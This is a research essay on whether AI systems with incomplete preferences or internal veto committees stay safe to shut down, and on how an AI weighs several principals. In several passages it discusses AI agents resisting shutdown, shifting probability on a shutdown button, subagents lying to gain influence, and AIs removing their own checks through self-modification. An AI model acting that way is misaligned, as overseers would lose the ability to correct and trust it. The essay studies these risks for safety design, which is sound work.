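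Before any offers arrive, the friends could sign a contract. John promises not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David promises not to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. This fills both gaps in the pair's preferences, so their ranking from best to worst is now sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether David should sign depends on how likely each offer is. Suppose the pair is equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and then gets one offer, with an 80 percent chance of pepperoni and a 20 percent chance of anchovy.

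| | Ends with mushroom | Ends with anchovy | Ends with pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Both promises always bind | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| John's always binds, David's binds a quarter of the time | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 |

If both promises always bind, David does worse than with no contract. Pepperoni offers are four times as common as anchovy offers, so he gives up anchovy far more often than John accepts it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. As soon as the friends sign, a random draw settles whether each promise binds.

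If David's promise binds a quarter of the time, the contract adds 10 percentage points to the chance of anchovy and takes 10 away, so anchovy stays at 50 percent. Overall, the contract shifts 10 points from mushroom to pepperoni. Each friend values pepperoni 1 more than mushroom, so each gains 0.1 in expected utility.

Other terms would also leave both friends better off, but those terms depend on how strongly each friend likes each topping. When the chance of anchovy stays the same, the rankings alone are enough, because both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Nothing else has changed, so neither has a reason to refuse.

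### Why only maximizers would be stable

Wentworth and Lorell extend the argument to any system with finitely many options. They call a system's preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers some option B to an option A but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.

Such a system can add a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common, and raising the second makes it less common. If setting both probabilities to 1 makes C more common than it was originally, the system lowers the first, and if it makes C less common, the system lowers the second. The frequency of C changes continuously, so some setting restores its original frequency. The net effect is a shift from A to B, and the system already preferred B to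 A.

A system without strong incompleteness may still leave some pairs of options unranked, but a utility function can describe it. If we group together options that the system doesn't rank against each other, then for any two groups, the system prefers every option in one to every option in the other. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives the utility function.

Together these two claims suggest that only utility maximizers are stable. A strongly incomplete system can do better by its own original preferences if it commits to more complete ones, so it has a reason to change. Once it is no longer strongly incomplete, it is a maximizer and that reason disappears. Unless bargaining breaks down, Wentworth and Lorell see no other endpoint. They conclude that designers can't use incomplete preferences to make an AI safe to shut down unless someone finds a way around the argument.

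If they are right, a veto committee would stay cautious only until its members started negotiating. On the farm discussed earlier, the members for crops and wildlife could each agree to stop blocking some of the other's projects.

The post gives an intuitive argument and leaves a rigorous version to others. Its biggest admitted gap is that the subagents are short-sighted when they trade, comparing only the two toppings in front of them, but far-sighted when they sign a contract for the sake of later trades. This combination makes sense if something far-sighted sets a short-sighted system's preferences in advance. A designer could do that, and so could training, whose effects the next section examines.

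If the subagents also look ahead when they trade, the value they place on an option changes with circumstances. A mushroom pizza is worth a lot when many vegetarians want to trade sausage for it, and less as the time left for trading runs out. The contract would then have to specify a policy for changing circumstances instead of one ranking.

### Deals that fall through

The friends may also fail to agree on a contract if they expect different offers. Suppose David expects the offer to be pepperoni 90 percent of the time, while John thinks pepperoni and anchovy are equally likely. With the utilities above, David will sign only if his promise binds less than 22 percent as often as John's. John will sign only if David's binds more than 50 percent as often as his own, so no terms satisfy both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make a deal possible, since people who disagree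 about the odds can bet against each other, but they don't work this out.

Hidden information can block a deal even when the friends agree about the odds. When pepperoni offers are four times as common as anchovy offers and John's promise always binds, both friends gain if David's promise binds between one-eighth and one-half of the time. At one-eighth David gets the whole gain, and at one-half John does. If neither can see the other's utilities, each has a reason to pretend that he needs better terms, and they may fail to agree. One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Roughly, it shows that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile sale takes place. A contract that reveals private information only under agreed conditions might help, though the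 commenter expected that to take a lot of resources. Parts of one AI may be able to read each other's values directly, which would make hidden information less of an obstacle for them than for traders.

Even a contract that takes little effort to make may not be worth that effort. Suppose the friends start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The best contract that keeps the probability of anchovy constant moves only 4.8 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises each friend's expected utility by 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 4. A contract covering thousands of decisions would be easier to justify.

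Financial markets are a natural place to look for evidence, because anyone who arranged such contracts could charge for the service. Wentworth and Lorell ask why economists who deny that markets have a representative agent aren't rich yet. The contracts may cost too much. The economists may also mean something other than that markets lack a utility function, since a commenter who had reviewed the literature with a colleague found no result general enough to show that.

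Some of the trades a contract would rely on are impossible. In another commenter's example, John and David each prefer being alive to being dead, and John prefers freedom to prison. As a pair, they prefer "John free, David dead" to "John imprisoned, David dead", but rank neither against "John dead, David alive". These preferences are strongly incomplete, but the pair could benefit from a contract only if John died and David came back to life, and then both changes were reversed. When one of the trades has no chance of happening, the argument shows only that completing the preferences does no harm.

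### Planning instead of contracting

In the comments on the post, Thornley's main reply is that the result depends on a myopic veto rule, under which the committee judges each offer by itself. He proposes the Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. An agent that follows it never makes a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all its utility functions and better on at least one. The agent can choose any of the remaining sequences.

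Suppose now that the friends can get each new topping only by trading a particular one for it. They have mushroom, and they know they will be offered anchovy for it and then pepperoni for the anchovy. Both would rather end with pepperoni than mushroom, so they accept the anchovy. When pepperoni is offered, they may take it or keep the anchovy, because they still have no preference between the two. Either way, they avoid being left with mushroom, without a contract and without filling the gap in their preferences.

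Thornley thinks this leaves Wentworth and Lorell with a dilemma. An agent that sees the whole sequence can follow the Caprice Rule, so it has nothing to gain from completing its preferences. A short-sighted agent never learns that it missed the pepperoni, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell's argument still applies to a far-sighted designer who chooses a short-sighted agent's preferences. But that designer might want the agent's preferences to have gaps, and Thornley thinks designers should want this to keep agents from resisting shutdown.

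Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will get the chance to make. When someone offers the friends anchovy, they can't be sure that anyone will later offer pepperoni for it.

Thornley responded by treating the uncertain future as a lottery. If the chance that someone will later offer pepperoni for anchovy is 10 percent, accepting the anchovy gives John 1.2 on average (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3), while keeping mushroom gives him 2, so his veto is sensible. Once the chance rises above 50 percent, accepting is better for both friends, and under the Caprice Rule they accept.

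Another commenter objected that keeping mushroom is a mistake, however small the chance of a pepperoni offer. If the friends accept anchovy and no pepperoni offer comes, they end up with a pizza they don't rank below mushroom. If an offer does come, they can have pepperoni, which they prefer to mushroom. So accepting anchovy is never worse than keeping mushroom, and sometimes better.

Thornley showed that this way of reasoning leads in a circle. Take the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, which their owner can't rank, and suppose a dollar either way doesn't change that. Compare options by what each would give on heads and on tails:

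1. The egg beats a coin flip between the egg minus a dollar and the album plus a dollar.
2. That coin flip beats the album.
3. The album beats a coin flip between the album minus a dollar and the egg plus a dollar.
4. That second coin flip beats the egg.

Thornley is right that an agent with transitive preferences can't accept all four steps, and so can't adopt the commenter's principle. But the pizza contract doesn't rely on that principle, because it raises both friends' expected utility. In the single-offer example, friends who apply the Caprice Rule before they know which pizza they will start with must reject the plan in the first row of the table, since the plan in the third row is better for both. Friends who start planning only once they have the mushroom pizza, with one offer to come, will find nothing wrong with John's veto, so planning ahead replaces the contract only if it starts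 early enough.

Thornley also concedes that an agent with gaps in its preferences may not mind losing them. If it comes to prefer the egg to the album, it will choose the egg, a choice its earlier preferences also allowed. It therefore has no obvious reason to protect its gaps. Thornley calls this a serious limitation.

### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves theorems about the question in this exchange. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if (1) its preferences never force it into a sure loss and (2) it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when it could have done otherwise. The veto committee fails the second condition when it refuses anchovy and so misses out on pepperoni.

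Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, builds on one that Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley's rule eliminates every option that is worse than another, and then any option that is exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds that the agent shouldn't pick a plan if it earlier had an acceptable plan that was strictly better. The agent may choose any remaining plan, and the rule never requires it to act against its preferences.

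The preferences don't need to be complete, or even transitive. They only need to avoid any cycle of "at least as good as" that contains a strict preference. Under that condition, Petersen proves three main results:

- If the agent knows all its future choices, and reconsiders its plan at every step, it can end up with any outcome that survives Bradley's rule and never with one that doesn't.
- The same consistency holds when chance plays a part, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
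- If the agent instead predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them, the result holds without that proviso.

The proofs also assume that the agent's preferences don't change and that it has precise probabilities for whatever it is uncertain about. Within those limits, they refute Wentworth and Lorell's own summary of their argument, that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximizing utility. They don't refute the pizza contract example, which concerns agents that judge one offer at a time. The journal *Theory and Decision* has since accepted Petersen's paper on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*.

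### Trammelling

An agent could keep its preference gaps and still act as though its preferences were complete, because the rule might narrow its choices over enough decisions. Petersen calls this trammelling.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that subagents with vetoes won't strike deals that turn them into one maximizer if the agent they make up can foresee its choices, or at least assign probabilities to them. Their example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it was equally free to set off towards the water. The argument is conceptual, and Petersen asks readers to judge it as such.

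The theorems about trammelling cover agents that face decisions they never imagined. If these decisions involve no new options, the agent's choice among acceptable options stays as open as before. If they involve new options, trammelling can occur. In Steiner's case, for example, an agent that has given up the egg for the album must then refuse the egg minus a dollar.

Petersen proves a limit on this narrowing. Suppose the options fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many decisions the agent faces, its choice stays open between at least as many options as there are classes. For a POST agent, each trajectory length is a class, so the money-making AI from the previous section would never have to favour earning $3 in one day over earning $9 in two days, or the reverse.

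The limit holds only without chance events, and only if comparability is transitive, meaning that an agent able to compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. The pizza committee doesn't meet this second condition, because it ranks cheese below both mushroom and anchovy but can't rank mushroom against anchovy. Any committee that can't rank some pair of outcomes also fails the condition if its members all agree that some outcome is the worst. So the theorem protects Thornley's agents better than it protects veto committees.

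Wentworth, replying to Petersen a few months later, thought the definition of trammelling missed what matters for shutdown. As he understood the rule, the agent picks one acceptable plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If the shutdown button is pressed in one acceptable plan and unpressed in another, the agent would choose between them and then keep its operators from changing the result. Wentworth added that he didn't know how to solve the shutdown problem even with stable preference gaps, so he might be missing something.

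Petersen replied that an agent with several acceptable plans has no reason to shift probability from one to another, which is the indifference that Thornley's proposal needs. Thornley made the related point that an agent following the Caprice Rule can refuse to pay to shift probability between the egg and the album, and also refuse to pay to shift it between the egg and the album plus a dollar. An agent with complete preferences can't do both, because it would have to value the album equally with and without the dollar.

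But acceptable plans can include some that operators wouldn't want. A commenter asked about an agent that can get a better result with its button unpressed by first passing through a state where the button is pressed. If the agent foresees this, the rule prevents it from settling for the worse unpressed result, just as the friends couldn't settle for mushroom, so it will sometimes act in ways that affect the button.

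At the time of this exchange with Wentworth, Petersen hadn't yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed Dynamic Strong Maximality and met all of Thornley's other conditions. The question is less pressing now because Thornley's later condition, Neutrality+, already fills the preference gaps between gambles with the same possible shutdown times. Filling gaps would be dangerous if the agent started to rank trajectories of different lengths, because it could then have a reason to give something up for a longer one.

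## Do internal checks survive learning and self-modification?

Even if the members of a composite agent never strike a deal, the agent can still lose the balance of power among them. Training can weaken a veto, accurate predictions can give one member more influence, and a member can take control. The AI might also remove the checks when it rewrites itself, or build a successor without them.

### What training rewards

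In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or gradient descent might optimize a system's preferences in advance. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers in whichever direction improves its score.

Suppose the farm AI, with one member for crops and one for wildlife, is rewarded with the sum of what both gain. A plan that gains 4 for crops and loses 1 for wildlife would earn a reward of 3, but the wildlife member vetoes it. The AI misses that reward, so training favours any change that weakens the veto. After enough cases like this, the AI will act as if it maximizes the reward, whatever structure it started with.

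This pressure exists only where a veto or a preference gap loses reward, so a gap that never loses reward in training can survive. Trainers can also reverse the pressure by rewarding the gap itself, as DReST does.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models choose more decisively between two outcomes, and that the chance of a circular preference falls below 1 percent in the largest. The researchers interpret the decisiveness as emerging completeness, but say it is unclear whether the preferences are coherent or just random arrangements. The models also had to pick one option every time, so they could not leave a pair unranked.

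*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a similar trend across 20 models, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and circular choices among questions from Quora. But some models mostly pick the option in a favoured position, which can produce circular choices by itself. Without those models the correlation is −0.60 for the Quora questions. For a set of professional tasks it is only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

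Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, models passed in 59.5 percent of cases, and the best, Opus 4.6 with reasoning, passed in 80.1 percent. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 passed in 25, 54 and 41 percent of cases. Reasoning raised all three scores by 17 to 33 percentage points.

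The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison involves GLM-4.5. The base model, trained only to predict text, passed in 10.1 percent of cases, while the version with further training passed in 79.5 percent. Much of this difference may come from the scoring method. The researchers scored the base model from the probabilities it gave to each answer, and the other version from 20 answers per comparison, which can hide tiny dips that probabilities reveal. On a measure that tolerates small dips, the two versions score almost the same, 0.964 and 0.957.

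These failures are also not the preference gaps that safety designs rely on. An agent with a preference gap would sometimes choose one option and sometimes the other. Ajayi and colleagues found that models usually chose the same option nearly every time, but that these confident choices conflicted with each other.

The conflicts may arise because a model contains several consistent rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on four kinds of question, including which of two people a runaway car should hit. In nearly all cases, one ranking plus random noise couldn't explain the circular choices. A statistical model that draws one of several rankings before each answer often predicted unseen choices better.

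Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to the car dilemmas took nearly five rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's took one. Human answers split into three rankings. The most common (59 percent) protected children and pregnant women, and the next (26 percent) protected doctors, executives and other high-status people. Gemma 4 31B matched only the most common one. An AI that had lost its minority members might look like this, but the study gives no sign of a general drift towards one ranking. Between the older, smaller Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, the number of rankings fell from about two to one on the dilemmas but rose from one to three on judging jokes.

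Having several rankings can also be a sign that a model is confused. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st by population among 50 American cities in its main ranking, but third in rankings that account for 41 percent of its answers. A mixture of rankings also isn't a committee, because the ranking that is drawn decides alone and the others cannot block it. The prediction that training puts pressure on vetoes is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, since none of these studies gave a model vetoes and then followed it through training.

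### Influence that follows accuracy

Influence can also shift because the members agreed in advance that it should. Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked how a machine should act for two principals with different goals and different beliefs. He assumed they would want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that nobody can improve for one principal without making the other worse off. He proved that such a policy always maximizes a score of this form:

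w₁ · P₁(events) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(events) · E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and P₁(events) is the probability that principal 1's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions. E₁[U₁] is principal 1's expected utility under its own beliefs. Each principal's starting weight is multiplied by how well its beliefs predicted events.

Suppose the farm AI's two members start with equal weights, and each week the crops member gives rain a 0.9 chance while the wildlife member gives it 0.3. After one rainy week, the weights are 3 to 1. After five rainy weeks, they are 243 to 1, and the AI will accept a loss of 242 for wildlife to gain 1 for crops. If the wildlife member learns to forecast as well as the crops member, the ratio stops growing, but it falls only if the wildlife member starts to forecast better than the crops member. A member that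 gives zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all its influence.

Critch and Russell explain why principals would agree to this in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for an even split. A robot that keeps fixed weights can't follow this policy. It gives everything to one person if that person's weight is above two-thirds, and splits the cake if both weights are below two-thirds.

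The policy works like a bet, and being right about a cake's colour doesn't make someone more deserving of it. Likewise, the farm's wildlife doesn't matter less just because its representative is bad at forecasting rain. Critch says that a person whose values shifted this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

Nash bargaining doesn't prevent the weights from shifting if the members bargain once, at the start, over complete policies. Nash's rule always picks a Pareto-optimal policy, so Critch's theorem applies to that policy. The weights stay fixed only if the members make the same predictions, in which case the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

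### Capture, lying and backing out

One subagent might also take over completely. Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, is developing a theory called coalitional agency, which treats an agent as a set of subagents that cooperate and compete. A critic replied that a coalition that bargains by Nash's rule seems inherently unstable, because its subagents may pick a leader at random and become an ordinary maximizer. Ngo answered that picking a random leader is very far from the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no one can do better without someone else doing worse. He agreed that coalitions can collapse, as countries often fall into dictatorship, but argued that coalitions also have a kind of stability dictatorships lack, because countries that become dictatorships tend to be overtaken by countries that don't.

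Ngo is right about the frontier when a good compromise exists. In the cake example, a random leader who takes everything gives Alice and Bob an average of 15 each, while an even split gives them 20 each. If half a cake were worth exactly 15, both would give the same average. The AIs described earlier that each need 60 percent of the universe for paperclips or staples have no possible compromise, so a random leader is the best they can do.

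The comparison with countries is weaker. Another reader pointed out that democracies have been dominant only since the 18th century and may lose that position once AI can replace most human labour. Competition also can't protect a coalition inside an AI that has no rivals.

A different commenter accepted that merging agents would aim for the Pareto frontier, but argued that this always produces an expected-utility maximizer, perhaps after a coin flip. That conclusion follows from Critch's theorem if the agents share beliefs. Their goals then survive as terms in a weighted sum, but no agent keeps a veto.

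Ngo argues that the members should stay separate because real agents can't plan for every situation in advance. A subagent that can't find the flaw in a clever plan may still warn that plans like it usually fail, and a merged agent might lose that warning. He expects coalitions and ideal maximizers to become alike only when agents can plan in the real world as precisely as the best engines plan in chess.

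Members also have reasons to lie. Critch notes that a principal might exaggerate its fallback point to win a larger weight. In the earlier choice between Boston and Atlanta, Alice would gain by claiming a fallback of 0.3 that she didn't have. Principals might also misreport their beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect them. Similarly, Ngo points out that when an AI gives more influence to its more confident parts, each part can gain by distorting what it reports.

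After the members settle a bet or flip a coin, the loser has little reason to keep the agreement. Critch and Russell say their scheme could make negotiations more successful only if the principals are still willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. If the wildlife member still has a working veto when the weights reach 243 to 1, it can block everything until the crops member agrees to new terms, but without a veto it can't undo a bet that went badly.

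Outsiders can exploit a badly designed coalition too. Suppose an AI spends a fixed budget on cake for Alice and Bob, whose utilities each equal the amount of cake they eat. If the AI maximizes the sum of their utilities, every division is equally good at equal prices, so a friend of Alice's can get her all the cake by selling it 1 percent cheaper when she eats it. If the AI maximizes the product instead, it spends half its budget on each of them regardless of price, so the discount gets Alice only about 1 percent more cake.

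### Tiling

An AI that can edit its own code or design its successor could remove its checks directly. Researchers say a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it, so the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines tiling in terms of trust. An agent's earlier self trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify the later self when given the chance.

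Their theorems cover agents that follow updateless decision theory. These agents do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation. Garrabrant's couple, who stick with Atlanta after losing the job offer, reason similarly. The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. If results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because it could do equally well by pretending to make the modification and then behaving as if it had.

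No realistic agent could plan its whole life in one calculation, so Demski and colleagues also study an agent that chooses one response at a time. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, it has to press a red or green button twice and has forgotten its first choice by the time it makes the second. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it presses red the other time, red has an expected value of $4 and green $2, so it presses red. An agent stuck like this has a reason to rewrite itself, and a second theorem assumes that such problems never arise.

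The most realistic theorem requires the agent to know that its later choices will follow the same rule, but not what they will be. But each self-modification can change only one response and can't trigger another modification. The agent must also estimate how good its best later choice will be without knowing which choice that is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you've found it. They describe their results as mathematical sketches and call the limits on self-modification severe.

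All of these theorems concern a single agent with one set of probabilities and one utility function, but they apply indirectly to some composite agents. Critch's proof treats a Pareto-optimal machine with two principals as a single agent that is unsure which principal's beliefs and goals are right, so the simplest tiling theorem can cover it. But the machine would then preserve its whole policy, including the shifting weights, and would have no incentive to restore the wildlife member's influence after five rainy weeks.

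The argument about pretending also applies to veto committees and to Garrabrant's geometric agents, provided they compare complete plans and care only about outward behaviour. But it does little to protect their checks. A committee with a reason to remove a veto can instead leave it in place and follow a plan in which nobody uses it. The theorems also rule out only a strict preference for modification, so an indifferent agent might still change if the opportunity arises. This is similar to Thornley's worry that an agent may not mind losing its preference gaps.

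### Proposed safeguards

DReST, which rewards the balance directly, is the best-tested safeguard, but language models trained with it still often gave something up to influence when they shut down. If trainers later switched to an ordinary reward, the original pressure would return.

Developers could also look for lost members by counting a model's rankings before and after each round of training. The method used by Chawla and colleagues reliably recovers up to four rankings from artificial data but does worse with five. They acknowledge that nobody has independently confirmed the rankings it finds in real models, and that it can't distinguish rankings from some kinds of correlated noise. The method also can't show whether one part of a model can stop another.

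Writing the weights down, as negotiable reinforcement learning does, would make any shift in influence visible. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) builds a simple agent of this kind and studies it in a simple environment. Designers who care more about balance than efficiency could hold the weights constant, but Alice and Bob would then each expect 20 from the cake instead of 27. Critch suggests principals could instead trade information for influence before the machine starts, which might bring their predictions closer together and reduce later shifts. He leaves the procedure for future work.

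Ngo proposes discouraging subagents from lying by having them use prediction markets to settle beliefs, auctions to choose plans and votes to settle values. He calls this work vague and tentative.

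## How should an AI weigh the interests of several people?

An AI that serves several people has to handle conflicts between them like those between the parts of a composite agent. Suppose Alice and Bob are its principals, the people whose interests it should serve, and it divides time on a shared machine between them. Alice would get a benefit of 2 from having all the time, Bob would get a benefit of 1, and each person's benefit is proportional to their share. The AI could maximize the sum of their benefits, an approach that Harsanyi's theorem supports. It could also maximize the product, as Nash bargaining does, or follow a decision procedure that both accept.

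If Alice gets a share s of the time, she gains 2s and Bob gains 1 − s. The sum of their gains is 1 + s, which is highest when Alice gets all the time. The product is 2s(1 − s), which is highest when they split the time evenly. Machine-learning researchers also use a worst-off rule, which maximizes the smallest gain.

| Rule | Alice's share | Alice's benefit | Bob's benefit | Total | Alice's share if Bob's scale is tripled |
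|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Product | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Worst-off | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 60% |

In the last column, the whole machine is worth 3 to Bob instead of 1, only because his benefit is measured in smaller units. Maximizing the sum then gives him the whole machine. Maximizing the product still gives everyone a share, and the split doesn't depend on the units, as with the choice between Boston and Atlanta.

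Maximizing the product can lower the total benefit. If Alice could gain 100 times as much as Bob from the machine, it would still split the time evenly and lose almost half the possible benefit. With ten people, it would give each a tenth of the time. The split also depends on the fallback point. If Alice could get a benefit of 0.5 without any agreement, her share would rise to 62.5 percent and Bob's would fall to 37.5 percent.

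The sum, the product and the worst-off rule belong to one family. *Projection Optimization* (2025) trains language models on the preferences of several groups, combining their rewards with a formula that has an adjustable power, p. At p = 1 the formula is the weighted sum, near 0 it approaches the product, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the worst-off rule. At p = ½, Alice would get two-thirds of the time. Of all these settings, only the product is unaffected by the choice of units.

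### What would people agree to?

Harsanyi's theorem allows people's utilities to have unequal weights. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) adds the condition that the group treats everyone symmetrically, which makes the weights equal. It uses this result to justify adding up users' utilities when training a language model. But equal weights mean little without a common unit for different people's utilities, which the theorem doesn't supply.

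Harsanyi had another argument for the sum. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) recounts that he and the philosopher John Rawls both imagined people choosing a rule together and thought everyone would agree. Harsanyi expected them to choose the sum, and Rawls expected the worst-off rule. Suppose someone doesn't know whether she will be Alice or Bob. Her expected benefit is 1 under the sum, 0.75 under the product and 0.67 under the worst-off rule. If she cares only about her expected benefit, she chooses the sum. But the real Bob knows who he is, and the sum gives him nothing.

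The choice of rule often makes no difference. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on two-player games, defines all three rules but reports only the sum because the rules largely agree. The exception it describes is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The sum often ranks an outcome where only one driver swerves as highly as one where both do, while the product and the worst-off rule rank only the outcome where both swerve highest. The benchmark uses each player's lowest possible payoff as the fallback point.

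### Cakes and procedures

Ngo objects to the sum with an example in which neither person makes better use of the resource. Alice and Bob each value every slice of cake equally, so two cakes are worth twice as much as one. If they merge into a single maximizer whose utility is a weighted average of theirs, it will give all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it will be indifferent to who gets the cake, so a 1 percent discount can sway it, as in the earlier example. They may want the merged agent to value fairness between them, but no choice of weights adds that value.

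They could flip a coin to decide who gets the higher weight, but the loser would want to back out.

Ngo also points out that the merger depends on utilities that either party can misreport. He therefore argues that rational agents should commit to an incentive-compatible procedure, one that each participant does best by following. In his example, "I cut, you choose", Alice cuts the cake in half because she knows that Bob will take the larger piece. On the shared machine, this procedure would produce the same even split as the product, without anyone measuring a benefit.

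Suppose half of a cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. Alice values the chocolate half at 0.8 and the vanilla half at 0.2, while Bob values each at 0.5. The product rule gives Alice the chocolate and Bob the vanilla, for benefits of 0.8 and 0.5, compared with 0.5 each if they split both flavours evenly. If Bob falsely claims that chocolate is worth three times as much to him as vanilla, the rule also gives him a third of the chocolate, and his true benefit rises to 0.67. So people can still gain by lying about their tastes, even though the rule ignores the units in which each person's benefit is measured.

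Under "I cut, you choose", Bob does best by taking the piece he prefers. If Alice knows nothing about his tastes, she can cut the cake into two pieces that she values equally, one with five-eighths of the chocolate and the other with everything else. Bob takes the second, so she gets 0.5 and he gets 0.69. If she knows his tastes, she can offer him the vanilla plus a crumb of chocolate and keep the rest, which is worth nearly 0.8 to her. So the cutter gains from knowing the chooser's tastes, but each can still guarantee themselves at least half the cake by their own valuation.

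Procedures also suit agents that can't plan for every situation, because a procedure can apply to cases nobody foresaw. Ngo lists several others, such as letting each party make one type of decision, letting a randomly chosen party decide, or voting between two options. He concedes that good procedures are hard to design, and that a group using one is hard to predict because the procedure has no goals or beliefs of its own.

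Someone still has to choose the procedure. Ngo suggests that the parties bargain over it, in principle using Nash's solution. The fallback point therefore matters here too. If Alice can do well on her own, she can hold out for a procedure that favours her.

### Replies to the cake example

One commenter objected that Ngo didn't take linear utilities seriously enough in the example. If Alice values the hundredth cake as much as the first, she will prefer a coin flip between no cakes and slightly more than twice as many to a guaranteed number of cakes.

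Suppose Alice and Bob each have enough money for ten cakes, and cakes for one of them, chosen at random, will be 10 percent cheaper. If they agree beforehand to pool their money and spend it all on that person, they can buy 22.2 cakes, so each expects 11.1. If they keep their money separate, the lucky one gets 11.1 cakes and the other gets 10, so each expects only 10.6. Pooling therefore gives both of them more cake on average. If extra cake is worth less the more someone has, maximizing a sum of their utilities with negotiated weights will divide the cake between them.

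Ngo agreed with all of this but said that the approach fails once the bargaining is even slightly less idealized. Each party has a reason to overstate how hard it is to give it cake, presumably to win a larger weight, and a party that learns it will get no more cake has a reason to defect. Ngo thinks these problems, which expected utility theory treats as messy details, are hints that the theory is missing something.

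The commenter is right about agents with linear utilities who sign an agreement before they know which of them it will favour. But on the shared machine, Bob already knows that Alice is the better user, so he would be right to reject maximising the sum of their utilities unless she pays him.

The other reply, mentioned in the previous section, is that any merger on the Pareto frontier produces an expected-utility maximizer. The commenter added that the merger needs a coin flip where the frontier is flat but not where it curves. The shared machine shows why. The split that maximizes the product also maximizes a weighted sum in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain, so Alice's weight is 1 and Bob's is 2. With those weights, however, every split scores 1 × 2s + 2 × (1 − s) = 2, so a maximizer would accept the even split but have no reason to prefer it. If both people valued extra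 time less as they got more, the frontier would curve, and a weighted sum could pick out a single compromise.

Ngo answered that the frontier isn't always reachable. He compares a merger to a marriage in which each spouse makes some of the decisions. If they can't always consult each other, some of their choices will clash, so they fall short of the frontier. They could reach it by making one spouse a dictator who takes the other's wishes into account. Few people would agree to that, because nothing would make the dictator keep listening. So both spouses keep some power and accept the inefficiency.

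Another commenter described how two AIs could get around the problem of trust. They could jointly build a successor, each checking the code that goes into it, then hand over their resources and shut down. Ngo thinks this works only if their goals are written out explicitly, since inspecting a neural network that nobody can interpret proves little. An AI could also cheat by changing itself before the inspection. For example, if it claims that it gets very angry without cake, it may benefit from making that claim true.

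People can't prove what they want by showing their code, so Ngo's worry about lying applies more strongly to an AI with human principals. His worry about defection depends on who controls the AI after the principals have agreed on how it should weigh their interests.

### Training on many people's preferences

Developers already combine people's preferences, usually without choosing a rule for doing so. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pools many people's choices between answers to train a model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if those people are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model follows an implicit rule for combining their preferences, which isn't the same as following society's preferences.

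Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) derive that rule in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of an answer, and they summarize a model by how far its choices push each feature up or down. Under that assumption, a model trained with RLHF affects people exactly as if it followed the choice of a randomly picked labeller on each question.

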